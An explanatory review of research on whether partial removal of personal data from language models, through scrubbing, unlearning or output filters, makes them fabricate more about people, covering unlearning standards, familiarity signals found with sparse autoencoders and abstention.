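# Can partial data removal make language models say more false things about people?

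## What partial removal is, and how to tell whether it makes errors more common

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or word fragment. Developers train it on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, that contain a lot of information about people, including biographies, news reports, court coverage, and phone numbers. Some of these people want their data removed, and European data protection law gives them a right to erasure and a separate right to have errors corrected. Developers can remove personal data from the training text, the trained model, or the model's answers.

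Partial removal takes out some of the data or knowledge about a person and leaves the rest. Removal is rarely complete, so does what remains lead the model to make more false statements about that person or somebody else? In 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. Magnussen and Böhme open their argument with this case in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*. Deleting the reporter's profession and leaving the crimes could make such a mix-up more likely, but it seems about as plausible that a model with less information would say less.

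A fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination, is a confident false statement that nothing in the training data supports. An abstention is an answer such as "I don't know." Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens* that a model repeating outdated training text gives a false answer without fabricating anything. Removing false text can therefore also improve accuracy.

### How a model holds facts about a person

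Whatever a language model can reproduce about Angela Merkel is implicit in billions of numbers, called weights, rather than stored in a separate file on her. Training adjusts these weights until the model predicts its training text well. The weights are arranged in layers. When the model processes a name, successive layers add information to its internal representation of that name, until the representation contains enough for the model to produce an answer.

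Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced which layers a model needs to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They fed some layers the activity produced by another name, such as Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still answered "German". If it did, the model did not need those layers for that fact. On average, a fact took about six steps in one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and eight in another, Qwen3 8B, often with unused layers in between. For 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, they also found a different, deeper route to the same answer. It is unclear whether models use these back-up routes in ordinary operation, but an intervention that cuts the main route may leave them intact.

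The wording of the question matters too. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for the components a model needs for one fact in one question format, such as an open question or a true-or-false statement. In a test on countries' official languages, switching off those components cut accuracy by 29% to 89% in the targeted format, but by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats. Direction also matters, since *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which further training on "A is B" did not teach a model "B is A". A model can therefore link a person to a trial when asked about the person, but fail to name them when asked about the trial.

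This makes the phrase "the model knows that fact" somewhat imprecise. Researchers also distinguish the facts from name recognition, a model's internal signal that a named person or thing is familiar, and either can disappear without the other.

### Why a missing fact yields a fluent answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They then asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, which he finished in 2001. All three gave wrong titles and wrong years (2002, 2005 and 2007).

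Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, when the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling and the form of a sentence about a birthday follow patterns, but the date itself can't be worked out from any pattern. A model that has learned the patterns can therefore produce a well-formed sentence with a date in it, even if the right date never appeared in its training text.

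Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using the same model as a judge that sorts statements into valid and invalid. For a model fresh from this stage they prove that, roughly,

rate of false statements generated ≥ 2 × rate of statements misjudged.

The correction terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones (for a birthday, 364 to 1) and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If a model cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it misclassifies about half of them, and the bound approaches 100%. A related result concerns singleton facts, which appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays are singleton facts, we should expect such a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

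A model can still avoid fabrication by abstaining, and developers could teach it to do so in the second stage of training, when they refine the model. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so guessing a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Models tuned to do well on such tests learn to guess, and deleting a fact about a person does not by itself change that tendency.

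### Where data can come out, and why some stays in

Before training, developers can scrub the text by deleting personal details or masking them, such as by replacing a name with a neutral marker. Scrubbing relies on software that detects these details, and Magnussen and Böhme note that the software can find a phone number without being able to tell whether it belongs to a private person or a company. The name of a disease is personal data only when the text ties it to someone. Developers can also leave out whole sources, but omitting a person's own website doesn't remove other people's pages about them or a translation of the same story.

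Deduplication, the removal of repeated copies of the same text, keeps one copy by design and tends to miss near-copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) examined duplicated passages in The Pile, a widely used training dataset, and found that almost 30% also had a near-copy that differed by no more than four tokens (words or word fragments). In a separate experiment, a model memorised such near-copies almost as well as exact ones. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages repeated up to about 100 times, but not of passages repeated more often.

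In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, listed passages it could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near-copies or overlapping fragments in the remaining data, and others were simple patterns that a model can continue without having seen them. A stricter filter, which also caught partial matches, reduced the figure to about 1%. This is encouraging for removing exact wording, but less so for removing facts, because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

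Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. One common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, making that text less likely, while ordinary training continues on text the model should keep. The result is usually partial. One reason is the redundant storage described above. Another is that nobody has a full list of the text that taught the model a given fact. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that text selected for convenience can omit records that contributed to what the model learned.

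Facts also imply one another. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. The problem is more awkward for a person, because if a conviction is deleted but the prison term is left, the conviction can still be inferred. Residual knowledge is information about the target that testers can still find in a model after unlearning. Relearning is the return of removed knowledge after a little further training, often on other data.

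Last, an operator can filter the model's output without changing its weights. A name filter blocks any answer containing a given name. Copilot's operator used one for Bernklau. Such a filter misses answers that describe someone without naming him, and it also blocks true statements and answers about anyone else with the same name. Xu and colleagues observe that where a product combines the model with search indexes, caches or stored conversations, those can bring removed information back.

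### Counting false answers

"More errors" is ambiguous. It can mean that more questions end in a false answer, or that the answers are less reliable when they come. A simple formula connects the two:

false-answer share = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are wrong.

Take 100 questions about one person. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented case | Answered | Wrong | Right | Share of answers that are wrong | False-answer share |
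|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 90 | 9 | 81 | 10% | 9% |
| After removal, without abstention | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | 70% |
| After removal, with abstention | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 8% |

After removal, the answers are about equally unreliable with and without abstention. But the model that keeps answering makes 70 false statements, while the model that abstains makes 8, one fewer than before the removal. Someone worried about the total number of falsehoods in circulation should be fairly content with the abstaining model, but a user who receives one of its ten answers should not be, since four in five of them are false.

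Real models differ in this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Their accuracy was similar, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The opposite illusion is also possible. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models on questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o looked similar when they answered, with 48% and 45% of their answers wrong. But Llama declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. By the formula, Llama gave false answers to about 8% of all questions and GPT-4o to about 43%. Declining so often also meant that Llama answered only 9% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. The safest practice is to report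 false, right and refused answers as shares of all questions, as *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, does for the same kind of test.

The formula doesn't measure how serious an error is, so a wrong birth year and an invented conviction each count as one error. It also doesn't count answers that are true but one-sided. If removal takes out an exculpatory fact (one that clears a person or lessens blame), such as an acquittal, but leaves the charge, a model can mislead without saying anything false. A test on personal data therefore has to record what the answers allege and omit, as well as how many are false.

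### What to compare the result with

Suppose a model gives false answers to 70% of questions about a person after partial removal. To interpret that figure one needs three comparisons.

- **No removal:** the same questions to the same model before anyone took anything out. If the figure was already 70%, the removal changed nothing.
- **Full removal:** the same questions to a model that has lost everything about the person. This separates the effect of leftovers from the effect of losing the facts.
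- **A person the model never met:** matching questions about an invented name. This gives the model's ordinary rate of fabrication about strangers.

If the error rate is also 70% after full removal and for the stranger, ignorance explains the errors and the leftover data does no extra harm. If both rates are 20%, the leftover data is probably causing the additional errors. The test with strangers could follow the method of Bang and colleagues, who asked models about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, so any specific details in the reply had to be made up. They used invented names for animals, medicines, businesses and similar things, but this test would need invented people.

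In unlearning research, the forget set (F) is the part of the training data (D) that a method is meant to remove, and the retain set (D minus F) is the rest, which the method must leave intact. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on only the retain set. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that nobody can tell the altered model from the retrained reference.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a widely used test, *TOFU*, on this plan. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and gave a model further training on all of them. An unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference is a copy of the model that received the further training without those authors. Because the authors are invented, the reference has seen no data about them, so full removal and the stranger are the same case. Questions about the remaining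 authors, real writers and world facts test whether unlearning one person damages what the model says about others.

When the data is about a real person, a reference model retrained without the forget set may still have learned the same facts from pages that nobody put in the set. If so, the reference is itself a case of partial removal, and a researcher who treats it as full removal will underestimate the effect of the remaining data.

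The usual score measures how closely the unlearned model resembles a reference model, not how often it says false things. For each question, TOFU divides the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded right one. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios have similar distributions in the two models. *TULIP* (2026), an unlearning method, still uses that test. The reference may itself fabricate, and researchers disagree about whether that makes it the wrong standard. The ratio also compares only prepared answers, so it cannot show whether the model would have abstained. Finding out whether removal makes errors more common requires letting each model answer freely and counting its false statements.

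## Four views on what removal does to accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether removal makes false statements more common, and about who should deal with them if it does. Some think that when an answer is suppressed, the model makes one up in its place. Others regard these inventions as ordinary model errors, which unlearning isn't meant to fix. Experiments with invented software packages suggest that removing false information can make a model more truthful. Some privacy researchers think that inaccuracy about people needs a separate remedy, because deleting a false statement doesn't supply the correct information.

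### Suppression leaves a gap that the model fills

The case for expecting more errors has four steps.

1. Suppression lowers the probability of the unwanted answer without specifying what should replace it.
2. The model can still write fluently, and it still treats the question as one that calls for a profession, a date or a name.
3. Probabilities add up to one, so whatever the unwanted answer loses, other answers gain. Most of those other answers are false.
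4. Developers often check only that the unwanted answer has gone, so a false substitute passes the test.

To illustrate step 3 with invented numbers, suppose a model is asked for an architect's profession and answers "architect" with probability 80%, "engineer" with 8%, "painter" with 6%, some other profession with 5% and "I don't know" with 1%. If suppression eliminates "architect" and the other answers keep their proportions, "engineer" rises to 40%, "painter" to 30%, the other professions to 25% and "I don't know" to only 5%. The chance of a false answer rises from 19% to 95%. Real methods don't redistribute probability this neatly, but nothing in suppression itself favours "I don't know" over a false answer.

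By the same arithmetic, the chance of a false answer can't rise by more than the combined fall in the chances of a right answer and an abstention. If the model had named the right profession only 5% of the time, suppressing that answer would add at most five percentage points of false answers, unless the model also began to abstain less. The argument is therefore strongest for people the model used to describe correctly, and weak for people about whom it was mostly guessing.

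Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, describe a dilemma for developers. Aggressive methods, such as running training in reverse, disrupt what the model has learned and tend to damage its other knowledge. Conservative methods make the target words less likely and substitutes more likely, which keeps the model useful but risks fabrication. In their hypothetical example, a developer replaces "physicist" with "artist" in "Einstein was a physicist". The model might then produce "scientist", which gives the fact away, or "dancer", which is false.

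*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, focuses on step 4. If the only test is whether the old answer disappears, unlearning can leave a model that makes up answers, or one that refuses to answer although its knowledge is intact. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) judges that a made-up substitute misleads users more than an admission of uncertainty does, so it does not accept replacing facts with plausible alternatives as honest unlearning.

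Step 2 is the most vulnerable, because some methods destroy fluency on the forgotten topic. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forgotten material. The model sometimes responds with strings that are not language, which *BLADE* presents as an advantage. Nobody is likely to mistake gibberish for information about a person, and an operator could replace it with "I don't know" before the user sees it.

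Defenders of the gap argument can reply that this works only if the gibberish appears reliably, and that operators selling a fluent product have a reason to prefer the conservative methods. They seem right about the incentives, but this reply narrows the argument from unlearning in general to certain methods. The argument also doesn't establish an error rate, so someone could accept all four steps and still not know whether the model misdescribes one in twenty forgotten people or nineteen in twenty.

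### The errors are ordinary, and the retrained reference makes them too

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match the retrained reference. They allow several ways to measure closeness to it. One common version requires, for every possible outcome S,

Pr[S with the unlearned model] ≤ e^ε × Pr[S with the retrained reference] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ are small tolerances. S can be any behaviour, including a false answer to a particular question.

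Yoon and colleagues argue that the purpose of deleting data from a model is to undo the data's influence, so the unlearned model should be compared with one that never had the data. The comparison model lacks some evidence and will sometimes fabricate. If the unlearned model fabricates in the same way, they consider the unlearning successful. They grant that users may dislike the result, but call such errors "orthogonal to the objective". They regard having the model abstain as a separate policy choice that should go by another name.

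Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They accept false answers after unlearning because the reference, or even the original model, may give false answers too. They suggest that the earlier fine-tuning (the further training that taught the model its new facts) may cause these answers, rather than the unlearning.

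In one example, Cai and colleagues asked a model to name a tour guide in Rome who had described conditions to the BBC as "nightmarish". Before unlearning, the model answered "Felicity Hinton". After reversed training, it repeated the word "the", and after another common method, it still gave the original name. After each of the two versions of their own method, it named Alessandro Russo, described once as a 50-year-old tour guide and once as a 60-year-old resident of Rome. Cai and colleagues marked both answers as a success. That is fair if the test is whether the model has stopped naming her, but the model now attributes her remark to somebody else, and there are surely real people called Alessandro Russo.

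There are still good reasons to keep the retrained reference. Cai and colleagues report a score for how well a model's answers about news articles it had to forget matched the right ones. The score was 0.644 before unlearning, 0.328 for the retrained reference and 0.003 after reversed training. A model that never saw the articles can still get partial credit by drawing on other text or guessing sensibly. Ranking models by the lowest score would favor the one produced by reversed training, which could only repeat "the". Keeping the reference also protects privacy, because a model that gives no answers about exactly those people who requested removal reveals who made a request.

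Tan and colleagues argue that resemblance to a retrained model is the wrong goal where false answers do harm, and that a refusal, a minimal response or even silence is better in those cases. They have some stake in this, since their own method scores lower on resemblance than the two conservative methods they criticise. Their objection is still a good one, and the inequality above strengthens it.

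Suppose that ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and the reference model answers a certain question about a person falsely 60% of the time. The unlearned model must then answer it falsely between about 53% and 67% of the time. The upper limit protects the person by restricting how many errors the unlearning method can add. But because of the lower limit, a model that has learned to abstain on this question, and so never answers it falsely, fails the test. The standard therefore ties the error rate to that of a model that nobody trained to be careful about this person.

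Yoon and colleagues could reasonably reply that their position allows a developer to unlearn first, then train the model to abstain, and compare the result with a reference model that had the same abstention training. If the model abstained on little-known people in general, its abstentions also wouldn't reveal who had asked for removal. So the dispute about the standard is partly about what to call the abstention training.

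The "orthogonal" view may not answer the complaint of the person described. For example, a model might correctly describe a lawyer as having defended a client accused of fraud, but after removal describe her as having committed the fraud.

If a reference model retrained without the data makes the same mistake just as often, the unlearning method did not malfunction. But removing the data still caused the mistake, by the reasoning of Yoon and colleagues, who describe errors from missing evidence as an expected consequence of removing information. Only a comparison with the model before removal can detect this harm, because the reference model lacks the same data.

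I conclude that "orthogonal" is a good answer to a regulator who wants to know whether the influence of certain data is gone, but a poor one to the lawyer. Blaming fine-tuning doesn't help her either, since the same developer may be responsible for both stages. But if the model had always described someone wrongly, removal may have changed nothing, and the view that these are ordinary errors is correct.

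### Removing falsehoods can make a model more truthful

In the cases so far, the suppressed answer has been true. If it is false, redistributing its probability can improve accuracy, because the true answer is among those that may become more likely.

The clearest evidence comes from programming. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. This is dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) tried to train two open coding models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, to stop recommending such packages.

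They chose 20 programming requests that led the models to recommend both real and invented packages. In each round, the model answered the requests, and software checked every package name against a saved copy of PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Training then made the invented names less likely and the real ones more likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to its original form. Once a request stopped producing invented names or had been used for five rounds, the model reworded it for the next round.

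The researchers tested the result on 40 new rewordings of the original requests. They also ran versions of the training that only suppressed invented names or only reinforced real ones. The table gives the share of recommended packages that did not exist, with the average score on four programming tests in brackets.

| Training | 7-billion model | 16-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% (67.0) | 27.75% (77.4) |
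| Suppress invented names only | 12.42% (68.7) | 7.11% (62.0) |
| Reinforce real names only | 12.06% (68.1) | 24.08% (64.0) |
| Both | 2.56% (68.6) | 6.13% (73.2) |

The suppression-only row is a problem for the strong form of the gap argument because it shows that suppression without a replacement can reduce fabrication. The rate of nonexistent packages fell by about two fifths in the smaller model and three quarters in the larger one. The test counted every nonexistent package, so the rate would have stayed the same if the models had only swapped old inventions for new ones.

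The last row restores some support for the gap argument, because the models did better when training also showed them what to say instead. In the smaller model, adding real names cut the remaining inventions by another four fifths. In the larger model, it made little difference to the inventions but avoided most of the damage to programming ability. In one example, about software for running websites, the invented names "wsgi" and "asgi" became steadily less likely while the real packages "uvicorn" and "wsgiref" took their place. The test requests were rewordings of the training requests, so the experiment shows that what the models learned applies to new wording, but it doesn't test new tasks.

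*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to ordinary text. The method retrieves passages from a trusted collection and uses a checking program to find parts of the model's answer that the passages do not support. It also looks for words that the model chooses inconsistently when random parts of it are switched off. It then traces the suspect words to particular units in the model and dampens about 1% of the units in each layer.

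Measured by a different checking program, the share of unsupported text fell from 27.1% to 11.8%. Wrong evidence raised this share more than a larger amount of missing evidence did. The share was 13.7% with 40% of the evidence missing and 14.5% with 20% of it contradictory or outdated.

Zhang and colleagues say that their method finds unsupported statements, and that an operator still has to supply a reason for deleting anything accurate. They also say that factual errors without support, failed retrieval and missing knowledge may instead require corrected evidence, a search system that feeds documents to the model, or direct editing of what the model asserts. If a model invents a conviction because developers removed the facts about someone's job, the model lacks knowledge. Suppressing the invention might stop that particular false statement, but the removed facts would still be missing.

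After their treatment, the model refused 19.1% of questions about the forgotten material, compared with 38.4% for an older method. They count the lower rate as an improvement, but whether it is better for a person described in the answers depends on what the answers to the other 80.9% of questions contain.

Could either result carry over to people? I see four obstacles.

A package name can be checked against PyPI, but no registry lists the true statements about a person. Spracklen and colleagues explicitly exclude open-ended factual claims for this reason. Court records or company registers could settle some questions but would not cover most of what a model might say about someone.

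Falsehoods about people are also harder to isolate than invented package names, where the name itself is the error. In the statement that Martin Bernklau committed the crimes he reported on, the name and the crimes are real, and only the link between them is false. Suppressing his name or the crimes would also suppress true sentences. Spracklen and colleagues say their approach fails when the error is spread across a clause.

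The checker can also be corrupted. If an attacker registers an invented package before the check, the software accepts it as real and training reinforces it. A false story about a person could also pass the check and be reinforced if the checker looks for support on the web and enough websites repeat the story.

Finally, there may be no correct answer of the same kind to replace the false one. A programmer who needs a package can usually use a real one. But if someone has never committed a crime, no offence correctly answers "What was she convicted of?", so the right response is to reject the question.

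The results should carry over best to separate details that a reliable source can check, such as an invented date of death or a post someone no longer holds. Magnussen and Böhme likewise expect unlearning to work better on wrong or outdated facts than on mixed-up identities and mistaken roles, even though a mistaken role can mean describing a reporter as a criminal.

### Deletion never supplies the correct fact

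Magnussen and Böhme start from the idea that privacy is more than secrecy. They draw on the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who counts distortion, the false or misleading presentation of a person, among the harms to privacy. Research on language models has mostly treated privacy problems as leaks. They found no discussion of the accuracy of personal data in the widely cited surveys they reviewed.

Unlearning removes or hides information but does not modify facts or add new ones. A model can't be expected to correct a falsehood if it has never been given the correct information. So even a perfect deletion leaves the model without an accurate account of the person, and accuracy needs a separate remedy.

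They add that a journalist whose name a chatbot refuses to mention may lose readers and potential employers. In their view, a chatbot that gives no information about people deprives them of control over how others see them.

The best objection appears in their own paper. A cautious operator may prefer no information about a person to faulty information, and someone who wants to stay hidden may not want a model to become more accurate about them. For a private person who never sought publicity, providing no information could be the right choice. To supply the correct fact, a developer must also obtain, check and update more data about somebody who may have asked it to hold less.

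Magnussen and Böhme can accept most of this. They want individuals to decide which data a model should use, so a person could choose to have it say nothing about them. They also want models to refuse to answer when uncertain, and they suggest penalising wrong answers about people more heavily in training. They object to treating deletion or refusal as the whole remedy.

A more technical objection is that tools for correction already exist. Yoon and colleagues describe knowledge editing, which changes what a model asserts about a person or fact, as a separate family of methods. But if correction needs separate methods, it is a different task from deletion, which weakens the objection. An edit may also be incomplete, since the findings of Elhelo and colleagues on question formats suggest that a correction that works in one format might not work in another.

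The two sides disagree less on the central point than their labels suggest. Yoon and colleagues say that unlearning does not guarantee factuality, and Magnussen and Böhme make a similar complaint. One side concludes that researchers should stop judging unlearning by its accuracy, and the other that operators should stop relying on it to protect people from inaccuracy. Both conclusions seem sound, and an operator could act on both.

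### Which facts would decide between them

The four views differ partly on what operators owe people, which no experiment will resolve. They also rest on different assumptions about six matters of fact.

- Does the name stay familiar after the facts have gone? The gap argument needs the model to go on treating the person as someone it can answer questions about. If the name becomes as strange to it as an invented one, the model may be more inclined to abstain.
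- What does cleaning do before training? A model that never learned an answer has nothing to suppress, so steps 1 and 3 of the gap argument do not apply. Errors could still arise if cleaning leaves misleading fragments, such as a crime without the role that someone played in the case.
- What survives unlearning? The defence based on the retrained reference assumes that the unlearned model resembles it. If the method leaves an accusation in place and removes the context, the model may make errors that the reference would not.
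- How often do models misdescribe the people they were made to forget? Comparing that rate with the rates of the original model and the retrained reference would separate ordinary errors from those due to lost data or to the unlearning method itself.
- Can developers teach abstention without making the model refuse questions about everyone else? If they can, the gap argument becomes a criticism of careless methods, and teaching abstention after unlearning is a practical answer to it.
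- Does completing a record work better than deleting it? If a model that learns of an acquittal reliably mentions it alongside the charge, correction has a strong claim to be the better remedy for people whose accusations are already public. If the model repeats the charge and drops the acquittal, some of them would be better off with silence.

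## Whether a model still recognises a name after the facts are gone

Partial removal could cause more false statements than full removal if the model still recognises a person's name after the facts about them are gone. An unfamiliar name gives a model a cue to abstain. Without that cue, the model answers even though it can only guess at the missing facts.

For a model to say more false things about a person because it still recognises their name, it must have an internal familiarity signal that affects whether it answers, and that signal must remain after the facts are gone. There is good evidence that the signal exists and decent evidence that it affects answers in some models. Much less is known about what happens to it after data removal.

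### Finding the signal

A model represents a name as a long list of numbers, and single numbers in the list rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few ingredients chosen from a very large stock:

representation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + … + a constant.

Each direction is a fixed list of numbers. Training penalises the program for reconstructing the representation badly and for using many directions at once, so only a few are active on any one word. An active direction often corresponds to something a person can describe. Researchers can also steer the model, which means adding more of one direction to the representation to see how the model's answer changes.

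Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's open model Gemma 2, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and had the model complete statements about them, such as where a player was born. They labelled an item known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They concede that some labels will be wrong, since a model can get facts right by guessing.

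They then looked for directions that were active on known names and inactive on unknown ones. To find general signals, they ranked the directions by their worst performance across the four types of item. The highest-ranked were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine".

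These signals are imperfect. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" signal was active for 53% in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama. The "known" signal was wrongly active for 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively.

### What the signal does to answers

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the signals affect behaviour in the chat versions of the models, which are further trained to hold conversations and sometimes to decline questions. They asked these models 100 questions about unknown items. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question. When they altered its weights so that it could no longer produce that signal, refusals fell sharply. The larger Gemma and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

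Strengthening the "known" signal did much less. Refusals fell slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. In one example, Gemma declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer after the researchers strengthened the signal. The familiar-name explanation predicts this failure, but the small average effect suggests that a missing "unknown" signal matters more than a strong "known" one.

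Steering is also crude. The researchers added a direction scaled to about twice the size of the model's whole representation at that point. Leo Barnhorst was one of the players unknown to Gemma 2 2B, and without steering it gave his birthplace as Berlin. With a moderate amount of the "unknown" direction added, it replied that it had no such information. With one larger amount, it described him as a professional soccer player, although he came from the set of basketball players.

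Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the signals produce these effects. Attention heads are the parts of a model that copy information from one word to another. When a question is about Kawhi Leonard, heads in later layers copy over the information that the model has built up at his name. One such head in Gemma 2 2B retrieved "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and another retrieved "NBA".

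These heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" signal reduced their attention to known names, and strengthening the "known" signal increased their attention to unknown ones. The researchers compared each signal with ten random directions. The "known" signal raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The top "unknown" signal lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in the smaller Gemma and all ten in Llama. In the larger Gemma, it did so for only one of the ten, but the second-best "unknown" signal did so for nine.

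This suggests that after partial removal, a familiar name still triggers retrieval of facts that may be gone. The attention heads could then carry over whatever is left. If removal erased a court reporter's profession but left the trials they covered, the heads would retrieve the trials. Nobody has traced this in a model after removal, but it would explain why an error about a person can be so specific.

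### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduces research into how Claude computes its answers. In the accompanying study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers broke the model's activity into features, which resemble the directions described above, and traced how these features influence one another.

Haiku did not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers had it continue a sentence about which sport he plays, outside the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default in any chat. Familiar people and topics suppress them. Features specific to Michael Jordan, for example, activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal, and Haiku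 answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport.

One example involves a known person and an unknown fact. When researchers asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it responded that it could not confidently name one. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

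Haiku recognised Karpathy's name but lacked the fact, so it gave a wrong answer from the right field. A reader would find that mistake much harder to spot than a random one. Partial removal might deliberately create a similar situation.

The study covers only a few prompts in one model, and the researchers had to push the features well beyond their natural levels to get clear effects. One result also fits poorly with the work on Gemma: activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, whereas the "unknown" signal alone made Gemma 2 2B decline almost everything. This difference is hard to interpret because the two teams used different models and tools. Anthropic's researchers think their features capture only part of the mechanism.

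### Famous names and unreliable facts

A later study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), separates familiarity from accuracy more systematically. Brzezinka tested four Polish models from the Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion weights, on names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names. Brzezinka used two measures of how concentrated a model's activity was just before it answered. At every model size, the better measure ranked a famous name above an obscure real one in at least 96% of pairs.

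Brzezinka measured accuracy separately, by asking each model five times who each athlete was and having another model grade the answers about the famous ones.

| Model size (weights) | Famous athletes fully correct, strict marking | Famous athletes correct, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

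The lenient marking is probably fairer, because the strict marking also failed some answers for being cut off at the length limit. Even under lenient marking, the smallest model described few famous athletes correctly, although it recognised them almost perfectly. Small models often identified the person correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

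The same study complicates the familiar-name explanation. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once, although two thirds of the questions concerned obscure or invented people. The models had a clear familiarity signal, but it rarely affected whether they answered. Making a name unfamiliar to such a model would not stop it from answering, because it already answers questions about people it doesn't recognise. Familiarity can therefore make partial removal worse than full removal only in models that have learned to abstain when a name is unfamiliar.

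### The signals after unlearning

At least one study has checked unlearned models for the signals that Ferrando and colleagues described. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.1 8B forget 20 real people. They ran training in reverse until the model gave no correct answers about the person or 200 rounds had passed. This somewhat weakened the "known" signals but did not strengthen the "unknown" ones.

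They also converted the model's internal representation of each name into the 50 closest tokens and counted how many related to the person. Reversed training left that share almost unchanged. So the model had largely stopped giving the right answers, but it had not begun to process the name as unfamiliar. The "unknown" signal strongly drives refusals in Gemma 2 2B, so its failure to activate is probably more important than the loss of right answers.

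Yamashita and colleagues propose a method that directly weakens the "known" signals and strengthens the "unknown" ones. It moved the signals, as expected, since the training rewarded that change. In a larger comparison on 100 people, they stopped every method before the model lost much knowledge about others. Correct answers about the forgotten people fell from 81.1% to 46.8% with their method and to between 65.5% and 69.1% with three versions of reversed training. Accuracy about other subjects barely changed.

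These results don't show how often a model makes things up. The scores measure only whether the model's output contains the correct answer, so an invented birthplace and "I don't know" both count as forgetting. The test of the signals also took reversed training much further than a developer who wanted a usable model would.

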